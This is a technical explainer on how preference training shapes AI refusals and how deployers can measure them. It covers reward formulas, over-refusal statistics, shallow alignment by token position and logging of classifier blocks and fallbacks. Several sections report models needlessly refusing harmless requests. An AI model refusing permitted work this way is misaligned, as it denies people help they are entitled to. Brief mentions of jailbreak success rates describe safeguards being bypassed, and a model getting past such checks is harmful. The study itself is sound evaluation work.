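A small β amplifies a preference for refusing, like any other preference, whether or not it is right. Suppose the reference model refuses a dangerous request 10 per cent of the time, and refusing scores 1 point higher than complying. At β = 0.1, the best policy refuses 99.96 per cent of the time. Now suppose the reward model wrongly scores a refusal 0.2 points higher for a harmless request that sounds dangerous. If the reference model refuses that request 2 per cent of the time, the best policy at the same β refuses it 13 per cent of the time.

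*Safe RLHF* (2023) keeps helpfulness and harmlessness separate during training as well. Annotators label the two separately, and the developers train a reward model on the helpfulness labels and a *cost model* on the harmlessness labels. They then train the policy to maximise reward while keeping its average cost below a limit. The software does this by maximising the reward minus λ times the cost, and raising λ when the average cost exceeds the limit. With a single reward model, the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness depends instead on the mix of training data.

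The "chosen" and "rejected" labels in public safety datasets don't always correspond to safe and unsafe answers. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, had GPT-4o-mini check two of these datasets. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2 per cent of the chosen answers were unsafe, because "chosen" meant only the safer of the two answers. In the single-turn part of HH-RLHF, 87.2 per cent of the rejected answers were safe, because annotators had often rejected them for being less helpful. These labels aren't necessarily mistakes, but a developer who reads them as "safe" and "unsafe" would teach the model the wrong lesson. Kumar and colleagues kept only pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one, which also worked best in Xu and colleagues' DPO experiments.

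### Measuring both kinds of error

A model that refuses everything never complies with a harmful request, so a refusal rate on harmful prompts means little without one on harmless prompts. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines the two rates with formulas from signal detection theory. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless requests that it refuses:

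$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. The *sensitivity* d′ measures how well refusals separate harmful from harmless requests. The *threshold* c measures how readily the model refuses overall, and a lower c means more refusals. A developer can lower c without improving d′, but the model then refuses more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones.

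Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, measured both errors in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. They trained it with GRPO, using GPT-4o to grade the answers, and compared it with models trained by other safety methods. The first two columns of figures are averages over their benchmarks. The last two are calculated from those averages with the formulas above, counting every safe response to a harmful request as a refusal.

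| Model | Safe on harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.7% | 4.7% | 1.72 | 0.82 |
| SafeChain | 59.3% | 2.0% | 2.29 | 0.91 |
| STAR-1 | 94.3% | 35.0% | 1.96 | −0.60 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 97.1% | 64.7% | 1.51 | −1.13 |
| SAVeR² without harmless examples | 99.0% | 47.7% | 2.38 | −1.13 |
| SAVeR² with harmless examples | 96.0% | 22.3% | 2.52 | −0.50 |

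RealSafe-R1 does extremely well when tested only on harmful requests, but its d′, which measures how well a model separates harmful requests from harmless ones, is lower than the original model's. It became safer by refusing more requests of both kinds. SAVeR² also refused far more than the original model, but separated the two kinds better.

The last two rows show the trade-off most directly. Sun and colleagues added harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training data, and rewarded the model for recognising and answering them. Needless refusals fell by more than half, while unsafe responses to harmful requests rose from 1 per cent to 4 per cent. Most of this change came from a shift in the refusal threshold, since d′ rose only slightly. The harmless test prompts are deliberately confusing, so a model would refuse a far smaller share of harmless requests in ordinary traffic.

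### The trade-off in current models

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audited 21 models and found almost no correlation between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones (r = −0.032). Llama-3-8B refused 11.12 per cent of harmless requests and complied with 0.30 per cent of harmful ones. Airavata, a Hindi model, did worse on both measures, with 40.70 and 11.70 per cent. These results are compatible with a trade-off between the two errors within each model, because the models also differ in how well they tell harmless requests from harmful ones.

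Models differ in how often they needlessly refuse biology prompts. *BioTIER* (2026) found that most of 52 models answered more than 98 per cent of its harmless biology prompts. The main exceptions were Anthropic's most heavily safeguarded models, while other Claude models answered between 86.3 and 89.4 per cent. *BioTIER* retested four leading models in July 2026, and the share of harmless prompts that each answered had changed by no more than about 2 percentage points. On the prompts that models should refuse, the share had changed by 12 to 28 points for three of the four. A provider can evidently change how a model handles harmful prompts considerably while barely changing how it handles harmless ones. Such tests cannot always distinguish a change in the model from a change in the classifiers around it.

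Anthropic's recent models differ in how well they refuse harmful requests and avoid refusing harmless ones. Anthropic reports that, on cybersecurity tests in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more harmless ones. It reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic, had high rates of harmless responses and among the fewest needless refusals of any recent model.

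OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cybersecurity *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around trained refusals, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In Astra's system card, OpenAI also reports that the model is less likely than earlier ones to refuse harmless requests or add unnecessary, judgemental caveats. The companies ran their own tests on different prompts, so readers can use the figures to compare versions from one company but not to compare companies.

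### From refusals to safe completions

Until 2025, OpenAI trained its models to either comply fully or refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the weakness of this approach with two prompts that asked for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. OpenAI's o3 answered the neutrally worded prompt in full and refused the one that began "Tell me how". The user could have had a legitimate reason for sending either prompt, and the information was equally usable in both cases.

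OpenAI's replacement, first used in GPT-5, is based on whether the answer is safe rather than on the user's intent. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to choose between three kinds of response. It answers harmless requests directly. If a topic is restricted but not forbidden, it gives general guidance without operational detail. When it can't safely help even in part, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives.

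Reinforcement learning then rewards each response by multiplying two scores between 0 and 1, one for helpfulness (h) and one for safety (s):

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A response can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives. Severe violations of the safety policy get a safety score of 0, and minor ones get something in between. Some invented scores for a borderline request show the effect:

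| Response | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operational detail | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| General explanation | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Adding the scores instead of multiplying them would give the dangerous answer 1.0 and the bare refusal 1.1, almost the same reward. With multiplication, an answer with a safety score of zero earns zero reward however helpful it is, and a bare refusal earns little.

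Yuan and colleagues compared this method with refusal training in two otherwise identical models, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The new method produced safer answers to *dual-use* requests, which could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. On clearly malicious requests, safety stayed about the same overall but fell slightly in the illicit behaviour category. Helpfulness on these requests rose by more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4, partly because the scale gives a bare refusal a 1 and a refusal with safety information at least a 2.

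Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's safety policy, reached similar conclusions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90 per cent of the new model's responses safe, compared with 87 per cent for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model's response more helpful 53 per cent of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30 per cent of the time.

The remaining failures also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7 per cent of o3's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's. These two models differ in much besides their safety training, so the new method may not account for the whole difference. In the controlled pair, the safe-completion model was about as safe as the refusal-trained one on these prompts and scored about 0.5 points higher on helpfulness.

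### Why partial answers are hard to count

A refusal is usually explicit, but a careful partial answer can look like an ordinary one. To recognise a partial answer, a grader has to know what a full answer would have contained. Judging whether the partial answer is safe also requires a policy on how much detail is too much.

The choice of definition can change a refusal rate considerably. *RefusalBench* (2026) had three model judges sort answers to biological research prompts into five classes:

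| Class | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Answered in full | 52.8% |
| Declined outright | 29.1% |
| Answered in part | 15.8% |
| No usable response | 1.3% |
| Declined indirectly | 1.1% |

The refusal rate is 30.2 per cent if only outright and indirect refusals count, and 47.3 per cent if partial answers and unusable responses count too. Individual models ranged from 0.6 to 94.9 per cent on the stricter definition, so the choice of definition would rarely change which models refuse most or least. The choice matters more when a deployer compares two versions of one model. If the new version replaces half of the old version's refusals with general explanations, the strict refusal rate halves even if the model reveals no more dangerous detail than before.

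OpenAI's main safety metric no longer separates bare refusals from careful partial answers. For GPT-6 Astra, the company reports a *safe completion rate*, the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within OpenAI's safety policies. Both kinds of answer count as successes. The metric suits OpenAI's purpose, but it doesn't measure how often Astra refuses. A deployer who needs that figure has to estimate it from the text of the answers, using a scale with a separate category for partial help.

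### Which tokens change

Trained refusals occupy only a small part of what a model writes, and researchers have tried to locate the change token by token. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, devised a simple test:

1. The trained model answers a prompt, always picking its most likely token.
2. At each position, the base model receives the prompt and everything the trained model has written so far, and ranks all possible next tokens.
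3. The researchers note where the trained model's token falls in the base model's ranking.

A position is *unshifted* if the base model also ranks the token first, *marginal* if it ranks the token second or third, and *shifted* if it ranks the token lower. For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, across 1,000 prompts, 77.7 per cent of positions were unshifted and 14.5 per cent were marginal. The remaining 7.8 per cent were shifted, which is above the range of 5 to 7 per cent that the paper gives for three pairs of models.

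Words that carried factual content were mostly at unshifted positions. In an answer about a dog breed, for example, the base model already ranked the breed's name first. The shifted tokens were mainly stylistic words, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", and words used in refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". Shifts were more common near the start of an answer. After about the first five tokens, the trained model's choice was on average among the base model's top five.

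Lin and colleagues conclude that this kind of training mostly teaches a style, and that the knowledge comes from pretraining. In their tests, base models given a system prompt and three example answers in an assistant's style matched or beat some fully trained models.

A small share of shifted tokens can still make a large difference. If one model begins "Sure" and another begins "Sorry", the rest of each answer may follow naturally from its first word. The test would then record only one shifted token, even though the two answers have opposite outcomes. This is because the test feeds the trained model's own words to the base model, so it measures whether the base model would have continued the same way rather than whether it would have started that way.

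The test also compares the trained model with the base model, so its results include the effects of supervised fine-tuning. Only one of the three pairs, Llama 2 and its chat version, involved RLHF. The other two models had only supervised fine-tuning, yet showed similar shares and similar shifted words. Much of the change in style therefore does not require preference training.

### Divergence by position after DPO

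The KL divergence between a DPO model and its reference model can be split by position, because the divergence for a whole answer is the sum of the expected divergences at each token:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim \pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

*Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) measured this divergence between a Llama 3 8B model trained with iterative DPO and its supervised fine-tuning checkpoint. Over 1,000 general instructions, the divergence was high for the first tokens and then fell sharply. The concentration in the first tokens is therefore not confined to refusals or to the effects of supervised fine-tuning.

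Much of the signal in preference data also seems to come early in the answers. Qi and colleagues truncated the answers in a preference dataset and trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the shortened versions. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training data | Win rate |
|---|---|
| No DPO | 21.45% |
| Full answers | 24.90% |
| First 50% of each answer | 25.19% |
| First 40% | 24.85% |
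| First 33% | 23.51% |
| First 25% | 21.13% |

Training on half of each answer gave the full benefit, but training on a quarter gave none. Reward models trained on human-written answers showed a similar pattern, so the effect does not depend on model-written answers. Half an answer can still be several hundred tokens, so the benefit is much less concentrated at the start than the KL divergence, which peaks sharply early on. Qi and colleagues also warn that training on truncated answers may improve benchmark scores while moving the model further from what people want.

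*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers an explanation for the peak. A language model tends to continue in the direction an answer has already taken. After the words "I'm sorry, but I", even a model without safety training will probably continue with a refusal, so training on the later tokens of a refusal changes the model little. Ordinary fine-tuning raises a token's score in proportion to 1 minus its current probability. This factor is 0.98 for an opening "Sorry" with a probability of 0.02, but only 0.05 for a later "can't" with a probability of 0.95. The same factor appears in DPO's gradient for the chosen answer.

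Safety researchers call the result *shallow* alignment. The model's safe behaviour depends heavily on how the answer begins, and it can be much weaker if the answer begins differently. *SafeSteer* (2026) illustrates how narrow the opening signal is. It searched for safety-related tokens in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Looking at only one position turned up refusal openers such as "I", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately", while looking at longer stretches also turned up words related to the meaning of safety.

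### Spreading safety over the whole answer

Some training methods also aim to make later tokens safer. Kumar and colleagues ran DPO in three stages, moving from easy preference pairs to hard ones. They counted a pair as easy if the model's own answer to the prompt before this training was closer in meaning to the safe answer than to the unsafe one. After each stage, the current policy became the new reference model.

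The tests used versions of three models, each with 8 to 9 billion parameters, that had their original safety training removed. On three sets of harmful prompts unlike the training data, the models gave harmful responses 23.5 per cent of the time on average after ordinary DPO, and 9.9 per cent after the staged version. Success rates for five kinds of jailbreak fell from 37.4 to 20.9 per cent. Needless refusals stayed at or near zero on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound unsafe.

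Kumar and colleagues tested how far into an answer the training reached by measuring how much the log probability of each token had fallen in 200 unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, the average fall was 3.3 after ordinary DPO and 9.0 after the staged version. A typical unsafe token in that range therefore became about 27 times less likely after ordinary DPO and about 8,000 times less likely after the staged version. In this experiment, ordinary DPO reached well beyond the opening, though its effect there was weaker than that of the staged version.

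The staged version may not have changed the balance between early and late tokens. Compared with ordinary DPO, suppression was about 3 times as large over the whole answer and 2.7 times as large between positions 20 and 100, so training seems to have become stronger everywhere rather than shifting towards later tokens. Replacing the reference model twice probably contributed, because each replacement resets the penalty on change to zero and lets the policy move further in total. The staged version still has a practical benefit, because it made unsafe continuations much less likely deep into the answer.

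*ShallowDefend* (2026) moves the decision ahead of the reply by training the model to write an assessment of the conversation, then a decision, and only then a reply. The KL divergence between the models with and without this training was spread across the assessment, peaked around the decision and faded afterwards. The change is therefore still concentrated, but on a judgement about the request rather than on an apology. When the researchers replaced the decision with its opposite, the safety of the reply changed accordingly, which suggests that the decision guides the reply.

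These results show that token positions are limited evidence of how a model was trained. Ordinary preference training typically produces a sharp difference at the first few tokens, but supervised fine-tuning can produce one too, and newer safety methods can produce a different pattern.

### What changes inside the model

Researchers have looked for the change inside the model by studying *toxicity* (insults, profanity and similar language), which is easier to study than refusal because a small classifier can score it. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) trained GPT-2 with DPO to produce less toxic text. Each layer of GPT-2 contains many neurons, and each active neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, its *value vector*, to the model's internal state. Some of these vectors make toxic words more likely.

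DPO reduced toxicity but barely changed these vectors. Every parameter in the trained model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, where 1 means no change in direction. According to the paper, many tiny changes together steer the model's internal state away from activating the toxic neurons. Those neurons could still produce toxic text if activated.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) found that quieter toxic neurons explain only part of DPO's effect. The study took several models before DPO and set the activity of their most toxic neurons to the levels found after DPO, leaving everything else unchanged. This achieved only 2.5 to 24 per cent of DPO's reduction in toxicity, depending on the model, so most of the effect must come from elsewhere in the network.

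The two studies differ on which neurons produce DPO's effect, but neither provides evidence that DPO deletes the model's capacity for the unwanted behaviour. Both concern toxic language, so it is uncertain how far their findings extend to refusals in much larger assistants. That the capacity may remain is consistent with the results by token position, in which training changes which answer the model gives more than which answers it could give. It is also consistent with a general finding that later fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, even unintentionally.

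## What the response itself reports: settings, stop reasons and refusals

When a request gets no answer, a deployer's log may contain a refusal written by the model, or a stop code or error, which usually comes from the systems around the model. Only the written refusal is direct evidence of how the model behaves after training. A deployer can record all three without extra computation, because they arrive with the response, along with the model's name, the token counts and other details of the call.

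### What one call leaves behind

In an API call, the deployer's software sends a request and the provider's server returns a response. The request names a model and contains settings, the system prompt, the conversation so far and descriptions of any tools the model may use. The response contains the answer, any tool calls and several fields about how the server produced them.

The table compares the response formats in Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* and Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints*. The second format is a public schema in the style of OpenAI's Responses API, and a deployer's own server can also follow it.

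| | Anthropic | Open Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | `id` | `id` |
| Time | From the deployer's clock | `created_at`, `completed_at` |
| Model that answered | `model` | `model` |
| Why the answer ended | `stop_reason`, `stop_details` | `status`, `incomplete_details` |
| Token counts | `usage` | `usage` |
| Tool calls | Blocks in `content` | Items in `output` |
| Settings | From the deployer's request | `temperature`, `top_p`, `reasoning` and others |

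An Open Responses server returns the settings, instructions and tools it used. Anthropic's sample response has none of these, so the deployer has to copy them from its own request. The deployer also has to track the version of its system prompt, because the server receives only the text. The deployer can name each version and store a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does. Open Responses lets the deployer attach up to 16 labels to a call, and one of them could be the prompt version.

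The logged request may not match the input the model received. With Open Responses, a request can contain just the newest message and the identifier of the previous response, so the deployer needs the earlier records to reconstruct the prompt. If the deployer sets truncation to automatic, the server may also cut part of an overlong conversation.

Some models have fewer settings to record. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature or return log probabilities (covered in the next section). The deployer can still set Astra's reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers, and should log that setting.

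A deployer that runs open weights on its own server can also record a hash of the weight files, the version of the serving software and the exact tokens the model received. No provider's classifier screens the requests or answers, so any block comes from a filter the deployer installed.

### Why the answer ended

Anthropic's API gives one of seven stop reasons, and each affects what the deployer can measure from the answer.

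| Stop reason | What happened | Use in measurement |
|---|---|---|
| `end_turn` | The model finished | Suitable for length and style; may be a trained refusal |
| `max_tokens`, `model_context_window_exceeded` | A limit cut the answer off | Leave out of length averages |
| `stop_sequence` | The model wrote a string that the deployer had set as an end mark | Length depends partly on that setting |
| `tool_use`, `pause_turn` | The model called a tool, or the server paused a long series of tool calls | Join to the calls that follow |
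| `refusal` | A safety classifier stopped the request | Count as a classifier block |

Anthropic reports that Claude sometimes returns an empty answer, ending its turn after two or three tokens with no content. This typically happens after a tool result, because Claude treats the turn as complete. A script that counts every empty answer as a refusal would therefore overcount refusals.

### Three kinds of "no"

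A trained refusal normally looks like any other answer. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists refusals by the model as standard text responses, separate from classifier refusals and input errors. So the deployer has to read the text, or have a grader read it, to find trained refusals.

Another Anthropic guide, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), says instead that model refusals and classifier blocks both carry the stop reason `refusal`. That guide dates from June, while the page that lists model refusals as text covers models released later, so the page is the better source on the API in late 2026. A deployer can check by sending prompts that a model reliably declines in words and looking at the stop reason.

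In Open Responses, an answer can include a separate refusal part. The schema describes its contents as refusal text but doesn't specify whether they come from the model or a classifier. A model can also decline in ordinary text, so an answer without a refusal part may still be a refusal.

A *classifier block* on Anthropic's API arrives as a successful response with the stop reason `refusal`, and a monitor that watches only for errors will miss it. The `stop_details` field normally names a policy category. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five:

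| Category | What the request might do | Billed if blocked before any output |
|---|---|---|
| `cyber` | Enable cyber harm, such as malware | No |
| `bio` | Enable biological harm | Yes |
| `frontier_llm` | Help to develop competing AI models | Yes |
| `reasoning_extraction` | Make the model reproduce its internal reasoning | Yes |
| `general_harms` | Fall under another part of the usage policy | No |

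Two of these categories protect Anthropic's commercial terms or the model's reasoning, so a block does not always mean that a classifier flagged the request as dangerous. The billing column is a rough guide to reliability, because Anthropic charges for early blocks in the categories where it measures few false positives. It does not charge for early `cyber` blocks, so a `cyber` block is weaker evidence than a `bio` block that the user asked for something harmful.

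The category can also be null, which Anthropic describes as a normal value for a block that fits no named category. A null category does not show that the model itself refused. The accompanying explanation is meant for people, and its wording may change, so software should not depend on it.

A classifier can also stop an answer partway through. Anthropic advises deployers to discard the partial text, but a deployer that does so loses the only sign of whether the model had begun to comply.

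*Errors* are the third kind. Anthropic returns a 400 error code when a request fails its input or copyright checks. OpenAI also uses errors for some classifier decisions. Its *Cybersecurity checks* describes an error with the code `cyber_policy`, which can apply to a single request from an organisation with zero data retention. This error can arrive in the middle of a streamed answer, so an error doesn't prove that the model wrote nothing.

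An OpenAI request may also return an error because of earlier requests, so a harmless question can fail because of what the same user, or even another user, asked days before. If suspicious cybersecurity activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may suspend access for one user or for the deployer's whole organisation. It can limit the suspension to one user only if the deployer sends a `safety_identifier`, a stable code for each end user. OpenAI says in its guidance on biological and chemical risks that a blocked identifier gets an error on all future GPT-5 requests.

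The company that hosts a model may add its own filter. On Azure, Microsoft checks both prompts and answers for OpenAI's models and returns an error that names the category of flagged content. The deployer can configure this filter, so its settings belong in the log too. Errors unrelated to a request's content need a separate count. For example, OpenAI returns a 429 error when traffic rises too quickly and a 503 error when a model is overloaded.

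### How a partial count misleads

Suppose a deployer switches to a new model version and compares 10,000 requests before the switch with 10,000 similar requests after it. These figures are invented:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals, found by reading the text | 300 | 120 |
| Classifier blocks before any output | 100 | 260 |
| Policy errors before any output | 0 | 20 |
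| Total | 400 | 400 |

Users would see no change in how often the product helped them, but the number of refusals counted from the text alone would fall by 60 per cent, and the number counted from the stop reason `refusal` alone would rise by 160 per cent.

Even the count of trained refusals does not show that training made the new model more willing to answer. The model wrote nothing in response to the blocked requests, and it might have refused some or all of them. If T is the number of trained refusals, B the number of requests stopped before any output and N the total, the share r that the model would have refused by itself lies in this range:

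$$\frac{T}{N} \;\le\; r \;\le\; \frac{T+B}{N}$$

The range is 3 to 4 per cent for the old version and 1.2 to 4 per cent for the new one. Because the ranges overlap, the new model may refuse less often than the old one, equally often or slightly more often. A deployer with the weights could narrow the ranges by running the blocked prompts without the classifier, but a deployer with only API access usually cannot.

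### Aliases and changing versions

An *alias* is a model name that the provider can point to a new version. OpenAI's `chat-latest` points to the latest model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI recommends other models for production use. It updated the alias on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. A deployer that called `chat-latest` throughout the autumn would record the same requested name each time, but the answers would come from at least three versions.

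If the returned `model` field contains a more specific name than the alias, that name identifies the version. If the field only repeats the alias, the deployer has to match the time of the call against the changelog. The changelog gives dates without hours, so the version behind an answer from the day of an update remains ambiguous. An alias can also resolve differently for different customers. OpenAI notes that its cybersecurity aliases resolve according to the access it has approved.

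A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. On 25 September, OpenAI fixed a bug in image encoding that had degraded how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna understood images. It kept the model names and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. A change in answers on that date would have come from the serving software, but in a log it could look like the effect of new training.

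Model names also vary between hosts. AWS returns `anthropic.claude-fable-5` for the model that Anthropic's own API calls `claude-fable-5`. A deployer that uses both needs to match the names before comparing versions.

### When a second model answers

*Fallback* sends a blocked request to another model. On Anthropic's API, the deployer turns it on for each request and either lets Anthropic choose the second model or lists up to three models. Rate limits and server errors on the requested model do not trigger it.

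If Claude Opus 4.8 answers after a classifier blocks Claude Fable 5, the final response has the stop reason `end_turn` and a null `stop_details`. A count of stop reasons would therefore miss the block. The response contains three other signs:

- The `model` field names Opus 4.8.
- A fallback block in the content names both models and the policy category.
- The list `usage.iterations` has an entry for each attempt.

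The list is the most reliable of these. After a fallback, Anthropic records which model answered and, for about an hour, sends later messages in that conversation straight to that model. No classifier stops these later requests, so their responses have no fallback block, but the list still marks each answer as a `fallback_message`. Bricken and colleagues therefore recommend basing analytics on the list.

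A streamed answer can contain text from two models. If a classifier stops Fable 5 partway through, Opus 4.8 continues from the partial text in the same stream. The first event lists Fable 5 as the model, and the fallback block marks where Opus 4.8's text begins. A deployer that measures tone or length should split the answer there. Without streaming, the API drops Fable 5's partial text, and Opus 4.8 starts the answer from the beginning.

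When OpenAI began rerouting some flagged requests in its coding tool Codex, notices telling users about it appeared first in an alpha version of the command-line client, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. OpenAI planned to add them to its other clients within days.

### Reasoning that the log lacks

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. A deployer that runs open weights can store this text, but API customers often get less. Anthropic lets deployers request a summary of the reasoning. Open Responses allows a summary, the reasoning text itself or an encrypted copy that the deployer can send back in a later request.

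A summary of a model's reasoning leaves things out, so when the model declines a request, a safety rule missing from the summary may still have been in the full reasoning. The summary's style is also poor evidence of how training shaped the style of the model's answers.

Some deployers ask for a "reasoning" field in the model's JSON output so that they can log the reasoning, but this can cause refusals. Anthropic lists such requests among the common triggers of `reasoning_extraction` blocks, and notes that the wording may be in a system prompt or a tool description. A deployer that adds the field could see its refusal rate rise the same day, even though the model hasn't changed. Anthropic suggests asking for a short explanation of the answer instead.

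Reasoning tokens also distort measurements of answer length. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of standard field names, specifies that the count of output tokens should include them. If a response uses 900 output tokens and 640 of them are reasoning, the user sees an answer of about 260 tokens. If a higher effort setting then doubles the reasoning, the total rises to 1,540 while the answer stays the same length. This is another reason to measure the answer in words or characters rather than tokens.

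### OpenTelemetry as a common format

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how software records its own operation. A *span* is its record of a single operation, with a start and an end. For language models, OpenTelemetry defines fields whose names begin with `gen_ai`, so a deployer can use the same names for several providers.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* assigns each field a level of importance:

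| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Required | Type of operation, provider |
| Required in some cases | Requested model, error type, conversation identifier |
| Recommended | Returned model, response identifier, stop reasons, token counts, temperature |
| Only if the deployer opts in | System prompt, input messages, output messages, tool definitions |

The text is optional because it often contains personal data. OpenTelemetry's Python library, for example, leaves it out by default. A default record can contain the stop reason for a classifier block but nothing that identifies a trained refusal, so a deployer studying refusals would find only the classifier blocks, which provide the least information about training.

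Software that translates between formats can also rename stop reasons. The Python library's standard list is `stop`, `length`, `tool_calls`, `content_filter` and `error`, although it accepts other values. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), converts Anthropic's `refusal` to `content_filter`. A deployer should store the provider's original value as well as the converted one.

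The recorded provider name can also be wrong. Calls to Google's models may appear as `gcp.gemini` or `gcp.vertex_ai`, depending on which Google service the deployer uses. Deployers can also call Gemini models through client software written for OpenAI's API, and OpenTelemetry warns that the recorded provider may then differ from the actual one. The model name in the response and the server address help identify the actual provider.

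The format is still changing. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), OpenTelemetry moved these conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, which had no official release as of 21 August. Earlier changes replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name` and `prompt_tokens` with `input_tokens`. A query for only the new names would miss older records, so each record should include the version of the conventions it follows.

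### One complete record

In this invented example, an employee asks a company's help desk assistant how to test a server for a known security flaw. The assistant calls Claude Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. The token counts come from Anthropic's own sample response. Each field has one of four statuses:

- *Observed* means that the deployer's software sent, received or measured the value.
- *Declared* means that the provider supplied it and the deployer cannot check it directly.
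- *Inferred* means that the deployer worked it out from other fields.
- *Unavailable* means that this deployer cannot obtain it.

| Field | Value | OpenTelemetry name | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and end | 2 December 2026, 09:14:07 to 09:14:19 UTC | Span times | Observed |
| System prompt version | helpdesk-v12, with a hash | `gen_ai.prompt.name`; custom field for the hash | Observed |
| User's message | Full text | `gen_ai.input.messages` | Observed |
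| Model requested | `claude-fable-5` | `gen_ai.request.model` | Observed |
| Output limit | 1,024 tokens | `gen_ai.request.max_tokens` | Observed |
| Answer | Full text, no tool calls | `gen_ai.output.messages` | Observed |
| Response identifier | `msg_01XF…` | `gen_ai.response.id` | Declared |
| Model returned | `claude-opus-4-8` | `gen_ai.response.model` | Declared |
| Stop reason | `end_turn` | `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` | Declared |
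| Fallback | Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, category `cyber` | Custom field | Declared |
| Fable 5's tokens | 535 in, 0 out | Custom field | Declared |
| Opus 4.8's tokens | 412 in, 264 out | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` and `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | Declared |
| Type of answer | Partial help | `gen_ai.evaluation.score.label` | Inferred |
| What Fable 5 would have written | None | None | Unavailable |
| Full reasoning | None | None | Unavailable |
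| Answer's probability under the reference model | None | None | Unavailable |

Fable 5 produced no output, so Opus 4.8 wrote all of this partial answer. The record doesn't show whether the answer's caution comes from Opus 4.8's training or from the help desk's instructions. It also doesn't show how Fable 5's training would have shaped its response.

The two input token counts differ even though both models received the same request. A deployer that tracks prompt length in tokens would record a 23 per cent drop whenever the fallback model answers.

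If the employee then asks an unrelated question about printers in the same conversation, Anthropic will probably send it straight to Opus 4.8, even though Fable 5's classifiers might have allowed it. The new record will have no fallback block and no policy category. To explain why Opus 4.8 answered, the deployer needs the conversation identifier, which links this record to the earlier one.

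## Token probabilities: what they show and who can obtain them

Token probabilities show how likely the model was to write each token in its answer, and how likely it was to write other tokens instead. A deployer who can score the same answer under the reference model can also measure how much training changed each token's probability. Recording even one token's probability every hour can reveal that a provider has changed something behind an API. The main obstacle is that several leading closed models do not return log probabilities.

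### Who can obtain them now

An API that supports log probabilities (logprobs) returns one for each token in the answer and, on request, those of the most likely alternatives at that position. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, by sending a test request to every endpoint (one model served by one provider). Of the 710 endpoints that replied, 164 (23 per cent) returned logprobs. These included all the available xAI models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series and many open-weight models. Among the providers that returned logprobs, xAI returned eight per token, Fireworks AI and Azure returned five, and the others returned 20.

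Access to the newest closed models is narrower:

| Model | Logprobs in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Possibly, with reasoning switched off |
| Gemini 3 models | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, for existing users |
| Claude models, through software written for OpenAI's API | No; the API ignores the setting |
| Open weights on the deployer's own server | Yes, for any token in any text |

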